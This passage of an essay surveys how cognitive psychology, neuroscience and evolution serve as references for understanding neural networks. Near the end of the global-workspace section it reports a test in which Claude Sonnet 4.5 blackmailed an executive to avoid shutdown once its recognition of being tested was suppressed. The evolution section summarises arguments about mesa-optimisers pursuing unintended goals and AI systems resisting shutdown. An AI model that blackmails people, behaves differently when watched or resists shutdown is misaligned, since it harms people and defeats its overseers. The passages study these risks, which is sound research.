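The simplest explanation for human-like biases in models is that models learn from human writing. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, argue that a model can learn a bias from text that doesn't describe it, because the patterns in which words occur together carry traces of how people picture a map or perceive differences between numbers. Shaki and colleagues were more doubtful. They expected texts to compare neighbouring numbers more often than distant ones, which should have made GPT-3 more confident about neighbours, but they found it was more confident about distant numbers. However, they did not count such comparisons, and the traces that Dentella and colleagues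 describe could be present in text that compares no numbers.

Human feedback may also cause these biases, since the people who rate a chatbot's answers may prefer cautious advice. In their last experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had strong omission and "no" biases. According to Dolan, neither the version before fine-tuning nor Centaur, the version fine-tuned on psychological experiments, had them. This is the most direct evidence about causes in any of these studies, because the three versions share the same original training. However, it covers only one family of models, and chatbot fine-tuning includes more than human feedback. A model that hasn't been fine-tuned may also answer erratically, which would hide a bias. In the study of 30 biases, the random program likewise showed no bias on average.

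People and models may also solve the same problem under similar limits. Salvatore and colleagues trained small networks on word lists, and the networks showed a U-shaped recall curve without being trained on human answers to memory tests. Liu and colleagues suggest something similar for faces, since small differences between faces are hard to describe in words for people and models alike. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) gave people and models a new kind of word analogy and found that similarities in meaning between the words interfered with both. Any system that stores related meanings close together may have this difficulty, though the experiment doesn't establish that.

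| Cause | Before chatbot fine-tuning | What should change the effect | In a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | Already present | Training on different text | Persists if the training text is similar |
| Human feedback | Absent or weaker | Different fine-tuning | May appear or disappear from one release to the next |
| Similar limits | Present if the limit is | Removing the limit | Persists until developers remove the limit |

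A researcher could test these predictions by taking two models with different biases and fine-tuning each on the other's data, repeating the training from different random starting points to see how much the results vary by chance. If a bias moved with the data, fine-tuning would be the likely cause, but if it stayed with the original model, the cause would be something earlier. To test for a limit, the researcher would change the limit and keep the training the same, as in the apartment example.

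If the models' errors came from patterns peculiar to English, they should change in another language. When the *BrainBench* questions were in Chinese, accuracy fell by only 2.6 percentage points on average, though Claude Opus 4.6 scored 6.0 points higher in Chinese than in English. Most of the errors therefore don't seem to depend on English wording, but they could still come from patterns in text, because Chinese texts may contain many of the same patterns.

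The causes can also combine. A model might learn a mild preference for inaction from text, and its developer might then strengthen it by rewarding cautious answers. For omission bias, the Llama comparison makes fine-tuning the best-supported cause, which suggests that a developer could change the bias without building a more capable model. The decline in larger models doesn't fit any of the three explanations neatly. Lee and colleagues warn against treating it as a general law, because models in the same family can differ in training as well as size.

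### Errors and effects outside the human record

These researchers drew specific tests from human psychology that they would probably not have invented otherwise. Few people would have guessed that asking GPT-4o to reason would make it worse at learning which vehicles belong together. Without the human study, the result might have looked like an oddity of one benchmark, and the researchers would have had no obvious reason to try faces next.

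The same method can lead researchers to mistake an unfamiliar error for a known human bias. A researcher looking only for human biases would not have predicted that models favour "no", because the people in the study had no such tendency. Cheung and colleagues found it because they reversed the wording of their questions. Otherwise, they would have counted many of the same answers as omission bias. Reversing a question is useful even when the hypothesis doesn't require it, since it can reveal errors that the human comparison would hide.

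Remedies that work on people may not work on models either. Psychologists have found that people judge more fairly if they consider the case for the opposite view. Lee and colleagues asked models to give a tentative answer, argue against it and then decide. On average, this increased the models' omission bias score. The researchers suggest that once a model has given a cautious first answer, further reasoning may only justify it. Having models state a general moral principle before considering the question worked better, although they also answered "yes" to both versions more often.

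People also disagree about which human biases are mistakes. Dentella and colleagues point out that a habit which violates logic in one situation can be useful in another, so anyone removing it from a model has to decide what good judgement would be in the given situation. For example, a self-driving car that never swerves to avoid a group of pedestrians has an inaction bias, but a car without that bias still needs a rule about whom to put at risk.

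Some of the human effects are uncertain. Liu and colleagues note that only some studies found that telling people to look for rules makes them worse at learning a hidden grammar. Describing what they witnessed impairs people's memory for faces, but not for a spoken statement, which is easy to put into words. Omission bias also depends on the setting. When Cheung and colleagues used everyday dilemmas from an online forum, the models still preferred inaction, but Dolan reports that people did not.

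If people are not reliably worse at the grammar task when they look for rules, GPT-4o's drop in accuracy on that task is no longer evidence that human failures predict a model's failures. Researchers should then give that result less weight when choosing the next task.

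## The brain as the reference

Human biases can suggest what a model might get wrong, and neuroscience can suggest what to look for inside it. A neural network's activations come from many small units loosely comparable to neurons. Researchers can record these units, switch them off or change their activations, much as neuroscientists do with neurons in animals.

### Units that respond to one thing

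For decades, neuroscientists have recorded from single neurons to find out what each one responds to. Some neurons in the visual part of the brain respond mainly to lines at a particular angle. Machine learning researchers have found comparable units in image networks, including some that respond mainly to one class of object. The obvious prediction is that removing these selective units should harm a network's performance more than removing other units.

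Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this. They scored each unit with an index modelled on the ones neuroscientists use:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. A score of 0 means the unit responds equally to every class, and a score of 1 means it responds to only one.

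The researchers then ablated units one at a time, by fixing their activations at zero, and measured how much worse the network did on new images. In a network that classified handwritten digits, selectivity barely predicted the damage (the rank correlation was 0.095). In a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing a more selective unit tended to do less damage. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

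The prediction failed partly because it relied on a simplified picture of the brain. Morcos and colleagues cite several neuroscience studies in which single neurons carried information about many things at once, but researchers could accurately read the relevant information from a group of neurons. Someone starting from those studies would not have expected the selective units to matter most.

The result also depends on how researchers measure importance. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured accuracy on each class separately. Removing one unit could cause a large drop for a single class, and a unit's selectivity predicted its importance to particular classes reasonably well. Such losses are hard to see in overall accuracy. If a network sorts images into 1,000 equally common classes, failing completely on one lowers overall accuracy by at most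 0.1 percentage points.

Ablating one unit at a time can also mislead when several units do the same job, because the others compensate. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) raises this problem in its review of the conflicting results. It cites one study that removed units cumulatively and found signs that selectivity helps, and another in which units selective for line angle mattered more than other units. The evidence is against the broad prediction about overall accuracy, but some narrower versions may be true.

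Ablation was more successful at detecting memorisation. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them. These networks lost accuracy faster than normal ones as the researchers removed units. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled images, the five that did best on new images also withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Researchers might therefore estimate how well a network will handle new images without setting any aside for testing, although Morcos and colleagues tried this only on simple datasets.

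### Poor input early in training

If a kitten can't see through one eye early in life, its sight in that eye may never fully recover. Children with cataracts face a similar risk even after surgery, and earlier and longer-lasting cataracts do more harm. Neuroscientists call this vulnerable stage a critical period and usually attribute it to biochemical changes that control when the brain's connections can easily be altered.

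A neural network has no such biochemistry, so this explanation gives no reason to expect a critical period in one. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, tested whether one occurs. They trained networks to recognise objects in 32-by-32-pixel photographs. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each photograph to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which removed the fine detail. After a certain number of epochs (passes through the training images), they switched to clear photographs and trained for 160 more epochs, so every network had the same amount of practice with clear images.

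When the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered. In the worst cases it made about three times as many errors as a network that had seen only clear images. The researchers also blurred the images for just 40 epochs, starting at different points in training. The network was most sensitive around epoch 30, and later blurring had little or no lasting effect. Kittens show a similar pattern when researchers cover one eye for 10 to 12 days at different ages.

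The comparison with animals also held for other kinds of poor input. Adult humans can adapt to seeing the world upside down, and the network recovered quickly after early training on upside-down photographs. Replacing the photographs with random noise did less lasting harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that the network learns nothing about images from noise, but learns from blurred photographs that images have no fine detail. Similarly, raising animals in the dark can lengthen the critical period and do less severe damage than raising them in the light but depriving them of sight.

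The critical period also appeared, although it lasted longer, when the researchers held constant the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. This test mattered because the learning rate in the main experiment shrank by 3% per epoch. By epoch 60 it was about a sixth of its original value, which left the network less able to correct its early mistakes and might have explained the result without any critical period. The critical period appeared in other network designs too, and adding layers made the damage worse.

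To find out what was changing inside the network, Achille and colleagues measured its Fisher information, which indicates how much the output changes when the weights change slightly. They used the total over all the weights:

tr(F) = E[‖∇_w log p_w(y|x)‖²]

In this formula, p_w(y|x) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to label y for image x. The symbol ∇_w is the rate of change with respect to each weight, and E is an average over the images and the network's own predicted labels. During normal training, the total rose quickly and then fell, even as accuracy continued to improve slightly. The total's rise and fall closely matched changes in the network's sensitivity to blur. Achille and colleagues compare this pattern to the brain, which forms many connections early and later removes some of them.

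They also measured the information in each layer. Networks trained on blurred images came to depend on their last layers more than on the middle ones, and the middle layers partly recovered only if the blur ended early. This fits the idea that the network loses its ability to reorganise, though a match in timing can't show that this loss causes the critical period.

*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) extended the comparison to lazy eye, using networks with two input pathways. A longer period of blur again lowered final accuracy, and deeper networks showed more permanent damage.

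These experiments support borrowing from the brain more strongly than the work on selectivity does, because several separate predictions held. They are also useful in practice, because developers often train a network on one set of data before moving to another, expecting the first stage to help. Achille and colleagues showed that the first stage can do lasting harm, even when the two sets differ only in sharpness. They do not claim that their networks are valid models of the brain, and biologists still have to determine whether biochemistry is the root cause of critical periods in animals.

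### A workspace inside a language model

A researcher can also borrow a whole theory about the brain, such as global workspace theory. It holds that the brain contains many specialised processes that work in parallel, mostly without our awareness. At any moment, a small amount of information enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can access. People can then describe that information, keep it in mind and reason with it.

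In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for something with the role of a global workspace in the company's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nobody designed these models to have a workspace, but the researchers thought one might develop during training because it would let many parts of a model use the same intermediate result.

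They started from the fact that people can put the contents of the workspace into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds the words that a model's activations make it more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text. For the activations h at one layer, the lens calculates

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

J is a table of numbers that gives the average effect, across 1,000 texts, of a small change in h on the model's final layer. W turns the final layer into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, norm rescales the values, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Averaging across texts separates the words the model could produce if asked from those it is about to produce in one particular text. The researchers use "J-space" to mean the part of the activations that a few of these words can describe.

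They then tested the model for five properties of the human workspace. In most tests, they swapped one concept for another in the model's activations and left the rest unchanged.

| Property in people | Test on the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| They can report the information | Ask it to think of a sport, then swap "soccer" for "rugby" | It answers "rugby" |
| They can bring a thought to mind | Tell it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence | The lens shows "orange" |
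| They can reason with the information | Ask how many legs the animal that spins webs has, then swap "spider" for "ant" | The answer changes from 8 to 6 |
| They can use it for many purposes | Swap "France" for "China" in questions about its capital, language and continent | The answers become correct for China |
| They don't need it for routine tasks | Swap "Spanish" for "French" in questions about a Spanish passage | It names the language as French but can still continue the passage in Spanish |

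The first result is not surprising, because the researchers built the lens to find words that the model can report. The other four are better tests of the theory. But the swaps did not always work. On 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, like the one about the spider, the swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In the test of many purposes, the predicted answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space before the swap.

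In one control experiment, the researchers identified each unstated concept without using the lens, then split its activation pattern into parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part accounted for only about 10–15% of the pattern's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger outside part changed the answer as predicted in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented the swap from affecting the J-space.

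Removing the most active contents of the J-space at the highest setting made Sonnet 4.5 fail almost every question that needed an unstated step, but it did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether a text was positive or negative. On mathematics problems, it lost much less accuracy when it could write out its steps. Writing may therefore partly substitute for the internal workspace, which would help explain why written reasoning is useful on some tasks.

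The J-space also has some of the structure that the theory predicts. It has workspace-like contents only in the middle and later layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. It holds around 25 words at a time and never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Attention heads pass information between tokens, and a small group of them carries the J-space's contents through the text. When the researchers inserted a concept into the activations and asked the model what it noticed, the model named the concept in 54% of trials. Switching off those heads reduced this to 9%, but switching off the same number of other heads did not reduce it.

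### Objections and the question of consciousness

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the study. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory call the finding a landmark but question how far the resemblance goes. In the same collection, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicates some of the findings on another model.

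Dehaene and colleagues' main reservation is that the first version of the study did not show ignition. In people, a stimulus near the limit of perception either enters awareness suddenly or fades away, with little in between. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model a mixture of two country names. The early layers followed the proportions of the mixture, but from about 38% of the way through the model, the activations switched sharply from one country to the other. This resembles ignition, but the switch appeared in the full activations as well as the J-space, so it may not be specific to a workspace. The experiment also tested a choice between two clear alternatives, not whether a faint stimulus enters the workspace at all. The neuroscientists suggest showing a model the same image at different levels of contrast.

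They also thought 25 words was a lot compared with the three or four items people can usually hold in working memory, but many of the words describe the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held about six of them at once across all layers, and only one or two in any single layer.

The theory's distinction between flexible and routine tasks is harder to test. Gurnee and colleagues cannot yet predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest that one could define a routine task for a language model as one that does not need it. The finding that routine tasks do not need the J-space would then be true by definition and could not count as evidence for the theory.

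None of these experiments shows whether the model has subjective experience, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that. They make a claim about function, which is that only some of the information in the model is available for report and reasoning. Dehaene and colleagues hold that being conscious of something means having it in a global workspace, so for them the functional evidence matters more. But this theory is disputed, and experiments on Claude can't settle whether it is right. Some other theories hold that consciousness requires a biological brain, or feedback loops of a kind that language models lack.

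The model's own descriptions of experience do not settle the matter either. When the researchers removed part of the J-space, Claude described its "experience" in more mechanical language. Its description of a person waiting for bad news also became more mechanical, so the change could reflect how the model writes about experience in general.

The study is useful whichever theory of consciousness is correct. In one safety test, an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 trials, but it often wrote that the situation was a test. The lens had already shown words such as "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When the researchers removed these and similar words from the J-space, the share of trials in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13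 of 180. Its good behaviour therefore depended partly on recognising the test, and a researcher who looked only at its actions would have missed this.

### When the methods fail on a system we understand

Researchers who borrow ideas from neuroscience often borrow its methods too. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much those methods reveal by applying them to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers fully understand and that powered early home computers such as the Apple I. They simulated the chip's 3,510 transistors as it started the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

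First, they disabled transistors one at a time, much as Morcos and colleagues ablated units. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of another 1,560 prevented all three games from starting. Others, which do simple jobs such as helping to add numbers, happened to be necessary for only one game. A neuroscientist might have wrongly concluded from this that the chip had a "Donkey Kong transistor".

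Measuring what each transistor responded to was no better. A few seemed strongly tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of those shown directly helped set it. Average activity in different areas of the chip had rhythms like those in the brain, but these were by-products of the computation. Searching for patterns across all the transistors correctly identified the chip's clock signal. But none of the results showed how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, which an engineering student would learn.

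*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, an earlier parable, makes a similar point. In it, a neuropsychologist studies a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She discovers that a computer needs its video card to display a picture, but she still doesn't know how the computer works.

A method's limitations can carry over to a new subject. Ablation shows that a part is necessary for some result, and selectivity shows that its activity varies with some feature of the input, but neither shows what the part does. A researcher who uses both on a neural network can easily end up with a list of important units but no explanation of what they do.

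One reply is that brains and microprocessors are too different for a fair comparison. Brains evolved, their neurons are noisy, and each neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. Jonas and Kording accept these differences but point out that many of them should make the chip easier to study, since it is small, predictable and completely open to experiment. They see little reason to expect the methods to work better on a brain if they fail on the chip.

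The choice of games is a more serious weakness. Starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once, so the experiments could not separate them. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that disabling transistors might have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single operation. Researchers who study language models can choose much narrower tasks, such as the question about the spider. They can also swap one concept for another, which is a stronger test than removing it, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from answering 8 but few would make it answer 6. The criticism therefore applies less to the workspace findings, though those findings still don't explain how concepts enter the J-space or how the model combines them.

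### How networks differ from brains

The brain has been most useful as a source of specific questions. Without it as a reference, few machine learning researchers would have thought to blur images only at the start of training, or to ask whether a model could continue a Spanish passage while reporting that it was French. But three differences between brains and models affect which findings about the brain are likely to apply to models.

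A developer controls a network's training examples, their order and the size of each weight adjustment, whereas an animal's learning depends partly on its age and on biochemical changes in its brain. The length of a critical period in kittens therefore doesn't predict how many epochs one will last in a network, and Achille and colleagues could change the length of a network's critical period just by altering the training settings.

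A network's possible connections are also usually fixed before training, whereas the brain grows new ones and removes others. Activity in the brain can circulate and sustain a thought. In a standard language model, information passes through the layers once for each token, but the model can use earlier tokens in its context without the rapid forgetting that affects human working memory, so a hypothesis based on that forgetting may fail even if the model has a workspace. The human workspace also includes images and other things that are hard to put into words, while the J-space consists of words because of how the researchers defined it. Most of the variance in the model's activations lies outside the J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that harmful behaviour could become routine enough to bypass it.

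Finally, researchers who have a network's weights can access every unit in it. They can repeat an experiment exactly, change one concept at a time, or train hundreds of copies under different conditions. For example, they can test whether a network needs selective units by training some networks with more of them and others with fewer, then comparing their performance. Neuroscientists developed many of their methods because they could do none of this with a living brain.

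## Evolution as the reference

An animal's organs and a network's weights both come from a process that repeats many times and keeps what scores well, without anyone designing them one by one. In evolution, organisms vary, and those that leave more offspring pass on more of their genes. Machine learning usually uses gradient descent, which calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the network's error, called the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. After enough repetitions, both processes can produce complicated structures that work well and are hard to understand.

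Steinhardt gave evolution less than 5% of the total weight in his forecasting, but other researchers have relied on it heavily. Some explain a network's internal structure by its training history, as biologists explain an organ by its ancestry. Others use evolution to predict what goals a future AI system might have and how suddenly its abilities might grow.

### Two ways to match the parts

Animals learn during their lives, and their species also evolve, so anyone who compares evolution with training has to decide which of these processes gradient descent resembles. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) describes the usual choice, natural selection, using the example of a program that learns to play Pac-Man. An outer algorithm, the learning procedure, edits an inner algorithm, which takes the screen as input and chooses moves. In the same way, natural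 selection edited the brain, which interprets the senses and controls the body. We can call this comparison the selection mapping.

In a later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes prefers another mapping. In this lifetime mapping, gradient descent corresponds to a person's learning between birth and adulthood. The genome corresponds to the code developers write, including the network's architecture (how its parts are arranged) and its reward (the score it receives for its actions).

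| In biology | Selection mapping | Lifetime mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Researchers trying out designs and settings |
| Genome | The weights | The code for the architecture, learning procedure and reward |
| Learning within a lifetime | Whatever the trained network works out as it runs | Gradient descent |
| An adult's behaviour | The trained network's behaviour | The trained network's behaviour |

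The two mappings lead to different predictions. Humans evolved where sugar was scarce, and many now eat more ice cream than is good for them. Under the selection mapping, they are like a trained system in an environment it wasn't trained in, so a network's aims may also lead to bad results in new situations. Under the lifetime mapping, people learned to love ice cream because its sweetness rewarded them each time they ate it. That is an ordinary result of training, and it suggests that developers should look carefully at what they reward.

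The mappings also lead to different expectations about sudden progress. Human technology has changed enormously in the past 100,000 years, while the brain has changed little. Under the selection mapping, this suggests that a network's abilities could outpace the process that trained it. Under the lifetime mapping, the brain's fast learning corresponds to gradient descent, which developers already use, so human history gives much less reason to expect a jump.

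Someone who only wants to explain a network's structure by its history doesn't have to choose between the mappings. The explanation requires only that the network developed in stages and that earlier stages affected later ones.

### Leftovers and by-products

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, begins her essay *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) with the cuckoo. For centuries, Europeans thought that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was glad to host it. Without knowing how the cuckoo's behaviour had evolved, they could hardly recognise the host as a victim. Saphra thinks researchers make a similar mistake when they explain a network by looking only at its final state.

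A feature of a trained network may look important when it isn't. Saphra uses examples from biology to describe several ways a feature could have arisen. For each one, the last column of the table adds the result we would expect if researchers prevented the feature from forming.

| Possible status of the feature | Example from biology | If the feature never forms |
|---|---|---|
| By-product | DNA that has no effect on the body | Little changes |
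| Leftover that has lost its use | The human tailbone | Any harm should occur early in training |
| Foundation for later abilities | Sensitivity to light, before complex eyes | The later abilities fail to develop |
| Competitor to another strategy | A strong sense of smell in an animal that relies less on sight | The other strategy develops further |

Ablating the feature in the finished network may not distinguish between these possibilities, because other parts of the network may have adapted to a leftover feature. Removing it would then cause damage even though the network could have worked without it.

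A pattern can also have a simpler cause than the one that would make it interesting. In some language models, words that are close together in a sentence's grammatical structure have similar activations. This might be because the model groups words by grammar, or because these words are often neighbours that frequently occur together, as "football" and "match" are in "My uncle drove me to a football match", unlike "uncle" and "football". Saphra finds the grammatical explanation more convincing for some models because they learn local patterns first, and learn longer-range relations more easily when they can build them from familiar short phrases.

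She also gives an example from her own work. Her colleagues had found that repeated training runs of a text classifier produced distinct clusters of models, which handled new examples differently. One cluster might have contained models that were learning more slowly and would later join the other. The final models alone could not have shown whether this was true. When the team examined checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, they found that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly part of it, though some others did move to the better cluster.

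Saphra proposes repeating any analysis of a finished network on several checkpoints. She accepts that some simple claims don't require this, such as claims about which units respond to a particular property. She also accepts that observation alone cannot establish a cause, which is why biologists who study antibiotic resistance have to expose bacteria to antibiotics.

### Preventing a feature from forming

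Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, including Saphra, ran an experiment of this kind in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). They trained BERT, a masked language model, on books and Wikipedia with 15% of the tokens hidden. A masked model fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, instead of predicting the next token.

In a trained BERT, some attention heads specialise in particular grammatical relations. When the model fills in the missing word "nests" in a sentence about building ugly nests, one head may focus on the verb and another on the adjective. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. Earlier studies of finished models had found that such heads could identify grammatical relations, and that removing them did more damage than removing other heads. But when Chen and colleagues compared training runs that differed only in their random starting points, models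 with more syntactic attention structure were not more capable, so the structure could have been a by-product or a leftover.

The researchers first tracked BERT during training. The loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Syntactic attention rose abruptly at the start of this fall and then levelled off. Soon afterwards, BERT began to improve sharply at choosing the grammatical sentence from pairs of nearly identical ones. This order suggests that BERT's grammatical ability built on syntactic attention, but two unrelated abilities could also have developed one after the other.

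To test the connection, they changed the loss:

L(x) = L_MLM(x) + λ Σ_i Σ_{x_j ∈ D(x_i)} γ(x_i, x_j)

L_MLM(x) is the usual loss for filling in the hidden tokens of text x. D(x_i) is the set of words that depend grammatically on word x_i, and γ is the strongest attention between two words linked in this way. Training penalises this attention when λ is positive and rewards it when λ is negative. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs.

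| Syntactic attention | Loss (lower is better) | Grammatical pairs correct | Average score on other language tasks, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 0.69 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 0.59 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 0.74 |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training made BERT worse at grammar, and the abrupt improvement never clearly appeared. This is strong evidence that syntactic attention is more than a by-product. Chen and colleagues call it necessary for handling complex grammar, but only some of BERT's ability depended on it, since the suppressed model still got 67% of the pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing. The penalty also discouraged BERT from using some of the most informative words in a sentence, so part of the damage may have come from losing that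 information.

Promoting syntactic attention did not help with grammar and harmed almost everything else, although the loss improved faster at first. The researchers explain this by competition between strategies. When they suppressed syntactic attention, the loss dropped suddenly at about 6,000 steps, earlier than usual, as if the model had found another strategy. They think this strategy used the whole text, regardless of which words were near the missing one. Suppressing syntactic attention briefly might give this other strategy time to develop before the model starts to rely on grammar.

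Suppressing syntactic attention for 3,000 steps lowered the loss by only 0.02, and the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. When the researchers lifted the penalty had a much larger effect. If they lifted it well before the other strategy emerged, syntactic attention still appeared, sometimes earlier and more strongly than usual. If they waited until after that strategy had emerged, syntactic attention never rose in the usual way. Lifting the penalty while that strategy was emerging produced the worst models.

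Chen and colleagues compare this to the critical periods that Achille and colleagues found by blurring a network's early training images. BERT's training text stayed the same throughout, so a critical period can also depend on which strategy a network learns first.

The comparison with evolution was useful because it provided specific alternatives to rule out and a reason to intervene during training. Chen and colleagues took another hypothesis, the idea of competing strategies, from earlier work on neural networks. They tested only one model design, but other teams could repeat the experiment on any network whose training they control.

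### An optimiser inside an optimiser

Researchers have also drawn on evolution to suggest that a trained network might pursue an aim its developers never gave it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) developed this argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities, such as plans, for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the optimiser was the person who designed it, because the cap doesn't search through possibilities.

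Gradient descent is an optimiser too, because it searches for weights that reduce the loss. Hubinger and colleagues argue that it could produce a second one:

1. Gradient descent favours networks that do well on the training objective, however they achieve it.
2. On some tasks, a network could do well by searching through plans itself, so training might produce a network that does this. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser.
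3. Nobody specifies the objective that this network uses to compare plans. It only has to lead to good results during training.
4. That objective may therefore differ from the training objective, and the difference may become visible only in new situations.

They illustrate the last step with a program that learns to find the door in a maze. If every door in training is red, reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the program might go to the door, or it might competently seek out the red objects.

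Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as a natural example of one optimiser producing another with a different objective. Natural selection favoured organisms that passed on their genes, and it produced humans, who make plans but don't usually aim to make their genes more common. Some people decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues say the analogy is only "evocative" and would not survive close scrutiny, though it shows to some extent that such a difference in objectives is possible, and their argument doesn't depend on it.

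Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many other systems in which a slow outer process, driven by real outcomes, constrains a faster inner process that may be misguided. For example, a company can plan its activities in detail, but it will go bankrupt if the plans are bad enough. If this pattern is common, the case for inner optimisers does not depend on a single species.

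*The Evolution Argument Sucks* raises the objection that evolution is not a person and has no goals for anyone to depart from, but it also shows how to restate the argument to avoid this objection. The restated argument is that evolution acts as a loss function, humans do not want to minimise that loss, and so AI systems will not want to minimise theirs. Its weak point is the inference from one species to all trained networks, because the human case shows that such a mismatch can occur but not how often it does.

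The maze example also doesn't require an inner optimiser, because a network that had learned to turn towards red would make the same mistake without comparing any plans. Researchers can observe the mistake in the network's behaviour, but they would have to look inside the network to establish that it searches for plans.

### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares uses human evolution to make a stronger prediction. He expects that an AI system will at some point become capable in fields far beyond its training, such as physics and bioengineering, and that its alignment (its pursuit of the aims its developers intended) will fail at the same time. He calls this change a sharp left turn.

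His main example is again humans. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and both behaviours spread their genes. Later, humans became able to reason about almost anything, and they reached the moon without generations of selection for better rocket engineers. But they still ate and had sex for the old reasons rather than to spread their genes, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex for pleasure without reproducing.

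Soares expects a system's abilities to improve without a matching improvement in its aims, because feedback from the world corrects only the abilities. A system can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately from many different tasks, so one that learns some of these lessons will tend to learn the rest. No such pressure moves its aims towards what its developers want. Safeguards that worked earlier, such as training it to accept being shut down, may then fail because a capable system can see that staying on helps it achieve almost any aim.

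This would be hard to test before it happened. Soares says that good answers to moral questions would not be much evidence against his view. He admits that people who are sceptical now may stay sceptical until it is too late, since he expects little further warning. Things that might change his mind include a technical understanding of intelligence, or systems passing certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, but he can't yet specify the thresholds.

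### Pope's objection

Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), argues that human progress jumped for a reason that does not apply to AI:

1. Animals learn much faster than their species evolve. A brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection changes the species only slightly.
2. When an animal dies, what it has learned dies with it, so each generation starts again.
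3. Humans pass on some of their learning through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.
4. Human progress therefore sped up because learning began to accumulate. The brain itself had been improving steadily, without a sudden leap.
5. AI developers don't repeatedly run billions of steps of learning, throw away the result and then make one small change to the design. They spend most of their computing power on a single large training run, in which each step builds on the last.
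6. AI training has no comparable reserve of wasted learning to release, so the human jump is no evidence that AI will make one.

Pope also uses the lifetime mapping to reject the argument about goals. A person in prehistoric Africa and a person in a modern city each have a brain that learned from its own surroundings, so they are more like two training runs on different data than one trained system in two environments. Modern condom use therefore doesn't show how a network will behave when it encounters something new after training.

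He does not rule out rapid progress, since AI systems could speed it up by doing AI research or gathering their own training data. But he thinks researchers should study those processes directly, and both seem to him easier to observe and correct than a sudden leap like the one humans made.

The second step is too strong, because young animals in some species do learn from older ones. Pope's account therefore needs to explain why human culture builds on itself so much more. The fifth step describes training well but leaves out what happens when people use a model. What the model works out in one conversation is normally lost unless a developer trains a later model on it, which is a small version of the waste Pope describes. He calls training models on their own outputs the riskier route to rapid progress, but he expects it to have limits without new experiments and to produce much less progress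 than culture did.

### Replies to Pope

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. People cite such cases even when they know the mechanism behind them and it does not directly apply to AI. His objection is a fair warning against discarding evolution entirely. But Pope's reasoning is close to Bartha's second condition, that no known difference should break the connection behind the prediction. If accumulated culture explains the whole human jump, and AI training has nothing comparable, the analogy fails on this point, but whether culture explains all of it is an open question.

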